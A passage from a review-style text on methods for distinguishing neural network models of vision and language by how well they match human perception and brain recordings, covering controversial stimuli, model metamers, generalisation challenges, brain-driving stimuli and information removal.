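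When two models label an image differently, people's answers cannot agree with both, so at least one model fails to predict those answers. The researcher does not need to know the correct label. An ordinary adversarial image may not separate the models, because it can cause both to make the same mistake.

The team applied this to nine models of handwritten digit recognition. They selected 20 images for each of the 36 pairs of models, added 100 ordinary digits, and asked 30 people to rate how likely each digit was to be present in each image. When two networks trained only to assign labels disagreed, the images usually looked meaningless to people, which was evidence against both networks. When one of these networks disagreed with a model that learns what each digit looks like, people almost always recognised the digit that the second model had identified.

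The model that best predicted people's ratings was of this second kind. It has a separate network for each digit and classifies an image by how well each network accounts for it. To check whether the separate networks explained its success, the team trained ten ordinary networks, one per digit, and found no improvement. Adding images without digits to an ordinary network's training did not stop it from finding digits in meaningless images. In a second experiment, on small photographs of objects, a model trained both to label images and to learn their distribution did best. No model fully explained people's answers in either task.

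These results come from two simple tasks, and the search for controversial images does not always succeed. If two models assign the same classes to the same regions of image space, no such image exists, and their tie in behaviour may be real. Testing models on bizarre images where they disagree shows which one generalises more like people do to unfamiliar images, but not which better describes ordinary vision.

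The idea extends to language, where a researcher cannot change a stimulus in tiny steps. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgements*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues compared nine models, from simple word-sequence statistics to transformers. They used pairs of sentences for which two models disagree about which is more likely.

For brain recordings, the equivalent would be a stimulus for which two networks' fitted mappings predict different responses. A wrong prediction might then come from the mapping, which the researcher fitted on ordinary stimuli, rather than from the network. The researcher could reduce this risk by refitting each mapping on different stimuli and checking that the predictions still differ.

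#### Model metamers

A network that measured only an image's average brightness would respond identically to a photograph of a cat and a plain grey square of equal brightness. The two images are metamers for that network, meaning physically different stimuli that produce the same activations. If a network ignores the same differences that people ignore when they recognise things, people should recognise its metamers.

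In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) recorded a network's activations at one stage for a natural image, then changed a noise image step by step until its activations matched. They kept the resulting image, called a metamer, only if the match was far better than between random pairs of images and the network gave the metamer and the natural image the same label. People then assigned each metamer to one of 16 categories.

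The networks recognised their own metamers, as intended. People recognised metamers from early stages, which look much like the original image, but did little better than chance with those from the last stages. All ten object-recognition networks in the first two experiments showed this mismatch with people, including the two that ranked highest on a neural prediction benchmark at the time. Networks trained without labels showed it too, as did networks that recognise spoken words.

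The test also distinguished two modified versions of the same network that were equally resistant to adversarial images. One had filters that prevent fine detail from distorting the signal when the network shrinks the image, and the other had a first stage that imitated V1. People recognised the metamers of the version with the filters far more often.

Across 26 vision networks, how well people recognised the metamers did not correlate significantly with Brain-Scores for V1, V2, V4 or IT after a Bonferroni correction. Unreliable measurements cannot explain this, since the data were reliable enough to allow a correlation of up to 0.92 in IT. But the networks had fairly similar Brain-Scores, which makes a strong correlation harder to find.

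Networks also failed to recognise one another's metamers, and the metamers they found easiest were also the easiest for people. Much of what each network ignores is therefore specific to that network. This fits Chen and Bonner's account, because a comparison on natural images that relies on shared dimensions would miss these differences.

Passing the metamer test is weak evidence on its own. A network that copied its input would pass, because only the original image would match its activations, but it wouldn't recognise anything. Failing the test shows that the network's features alone can't explain how people recognise things, though the brain may still have those features. When every candidate model's late-stage metamers look like noise, all the models fail and the test can't tell them apart. *MAME* extends the method by using people's perceptual feedback to guide the search for metamers.

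#### New kinds of stimuli

A less targeted approach is to fit the mapping on one kind of stimulus and test it on another. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* did this with neurons in V4, using natural and synthetic images. Early layers of a network predicted many recording sites well, but mappings from later layers often generalised better to the other kind of image. Two layers that tie on natural images can therefore score differently on synthetic ones. Combining two or three layers also often approximated a V4 neuron better than any single layer, and the best layers differed between the two kinds of image. This is a reason to doubt benchmarks that allow only one layer per brain area.

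The Algonauts 2025 challenge tested generalisation on a much larger scale. Its data came from four people who watched nearly 80 hours of film during fMRI (Scotti and Tripathy, 2025, *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners*). Teams had to predict activity in 1,000 patches of cortex. The training data covered six seasons of the sitcom *Friends*, three feature films and a nature documentary (*Stacked Regression using Off-the-shelf, Stimulus-tuned and Fine-tuned Neural Networks*, 2025). For six months, teams could submit predictions for a seventh season and see their scores. The organisers then gave them one week to predict responses to films they had not known about, including a silent film, animations and a wildlife documentary.

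*TRIBE* (2025), which combines three types of input, placed first among 262 teams. Its average correlation was 0.32 on the new season of *Friends* and 0.21 on the new films, so the variance explained fell from about 10% to 5%. It scored 0.19 on an animated film and on the wildlife documentary, and 0.17 on the silent film. Its lead over the second team was larger than the gap between the second and the fifth.

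The fall in correlation probably reflects poor generalisation, but the films' noise ceilings may differ too. The challenge also ranks entire prediction systems, so an entry can win because of its mapping or because it combines many networks. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which network is most like the brain.

A test on new stimuli is no longer independent once researchers use its results to tune their model. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* reports a later result on the same films, for which leaderboard scores helped to set 24 coefficients, one for each combination of person and film. The paper rightly describes this result as adaptive and no longer an untouched test. For an earlier design choice, the researchers used a sounder procedure, holding out each of four training films in turn and choosing all settings on the other three.

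### Intervening

All the methods so far compare a model's predictions with responses to stimuli that a researcher chose or found. An intervention uses a model to cause a particular change in either the brain or the network.

#### Driving a brain area

Suppose a neuron responds to a property $x_1$, and in natural images $x_1$ is almost identical to another property, $x_2$. Model A has learned $x_1$ and model B has learned $x_2$. Both predict the neuron's responses to these images almost perfectly, and with noisy recordings their scores are indistinguishable. A researcher then uses each model to generate an image that should make the neuron respond strongly. Model A's image has a high $x_1$ and drives the neuron. Model B's image can have a high $x_2$ but an ordinary $x_1$, in which case the neuron barely responds. The same test works with images that each model predicts will suppress the response.

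*Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* found that several networks predicted responses in the brain's face, body and place areas with a score above 0.8 on held-out images. Networks trained on varied images did better than networks of the same design trained only on faces, even though one of the areas specialises in faces. Images generated from each of the high-scoring networks could be used to tell them apart.

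A failure is harder to interpret than a success because, according to Wang, Prince and colleagues' theory of prediction and control, the network may have the right features while the regression has the wrong weights on directions that hardly vary in natural images. Fitting the mapping on a wider range of images before generating new ones helps to distinguish this problem from wrong features in the network. The new images also have to be tested by measuring brain responses with a scanner or electrodes, because testing them on a second network can show only that the two networks agree.

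#### Removing information from a network

Researchers can remove a property from a network's representations and check whether its score falls. Toneva describes language models that had learned only from text but predicted activity in the auditory cortex while people listened to speech, probably because words with more letters usually have more sounds. When her group removed information about word length from the models' representations, the models could no longer predict this activity. If two models score equally well, removing the same property from each can show that one depends on it and the other doesn't. Researchers also need to remove an unrelated property of similar size, to check that the damage itself did not lower the score.

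Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, made language models worse at predicting brain activity and tested what other abilities the models lost. They used versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, and fMRI recordings from eight people who read a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six who read stories from a radio programme.

The method trains a model on two objectives at once. The first is ordinary language modelling. For the second, a small added layer learns to predict the fMRI signal from the model's representations, but training reverses the sign of the gradient before passing it to the language model. This makes the representations less useful for predicting the brain. A comparison model went through the same training with the brain images shuffled so that they no longer matched the text.

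Merlin and Toneva then compared the two models on over 200 datasets that test knowledge of grammar, meaning, word structure, reasoning and how sentences connect. A model won on a dataset if it was significantly better across six repetitions. The model trained against the brain won significantly less often, averaged over all models and recordings.

The difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it just missed significance on one set of recordings (p = 0.055), and results were inconsistent on the other, where the training had removed less of the match with the brain. Tested separately, none of the five areas of language showed a significant average difference after a Holm-Bonferroni correction. The comparison included only participants for whom the training had significantly lowered the brain score without significantly changing language modelling. A change can be real without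 being statistically significant, so the two models may not have been equally good at language to begin with.

Merlin and Toneva's experiment shows that fMRI recordings contain information that is useful for language. It does not show that a model has to process language as the brain does, so it does not support their conclusion that alignment with the brain is necessary for competence in language. Suppose activity in language areas follows whether a sentence mentions a person, and some of the 200 datasets also require that information. Training against the brain would remove it and lower the scores, but so would training against a computer-generated signal that followed the same property. Shuffling the images controls for the disruption caused by training but not for the loss of useful information, because a shuffled signal contains almost nothing about the text for the training to remove.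 A third model, trained against signals built from word length, word frequency and topic, would be a stronger control.

Models trained to predict the brain better beat the shuffled comparison in every setting. They beat the original models, from before this training, in most settings.

This result seems to conflict with the walk through weight space, which changed a vision network's IT score while leaving nearly all its answers the same. But the walk held the network's outputs fixed over a broad set of images, whereas Merlin and Toneva preserved only the prediction of words in the text that people had read, so other abilities could decline.

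### Choosing among the methods

| Method | What it costs | When models still tie |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment patterns | Recordings of many areas in several people | The models relate to all the areas in the same way |
| Recovery profiles | Repeated presentations of every image | The models recover the same response patterns |
| Controversial stimuli | A search for each pair of models and a new experiment | The search finds no image, or people's answers fit neither model |
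| Metamers | A search for each stage of each network and a new experiment | People recognise all the metamers, or none |
| New kinds of stimuli | New recordings that give a clean test only once | All the models fail to the same degree |
| Stimuli that drive an area | A second recording session after fitting | Every model's stimuli succeed, or all fail |
| Removing information | Retraining or editing each network, with matched controls | The models lose equally |

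The first two methods need no new experiment if suitable recordings exist, so it makes sense to try them first. The others are better suited to a short list, because the number of pairs of models grows quickly. Finding controversial stimuli for every pair of Höfling and colleagues' 47 models would require 1,081 searches, while a short list of five would need ten.

If several models still score equally well, a researcher can learn which of their shared properties matter by changing one property at a time. Among the 26 networks that differ only in their training task, for example, those trained to name objects matched the brain better on RSA in most areas than one trained to estimate the camera's own movement. But all 26 scored poorly, so the comparison shows an effect of training task only among weak models, and the effect might be smaller among the best ones.
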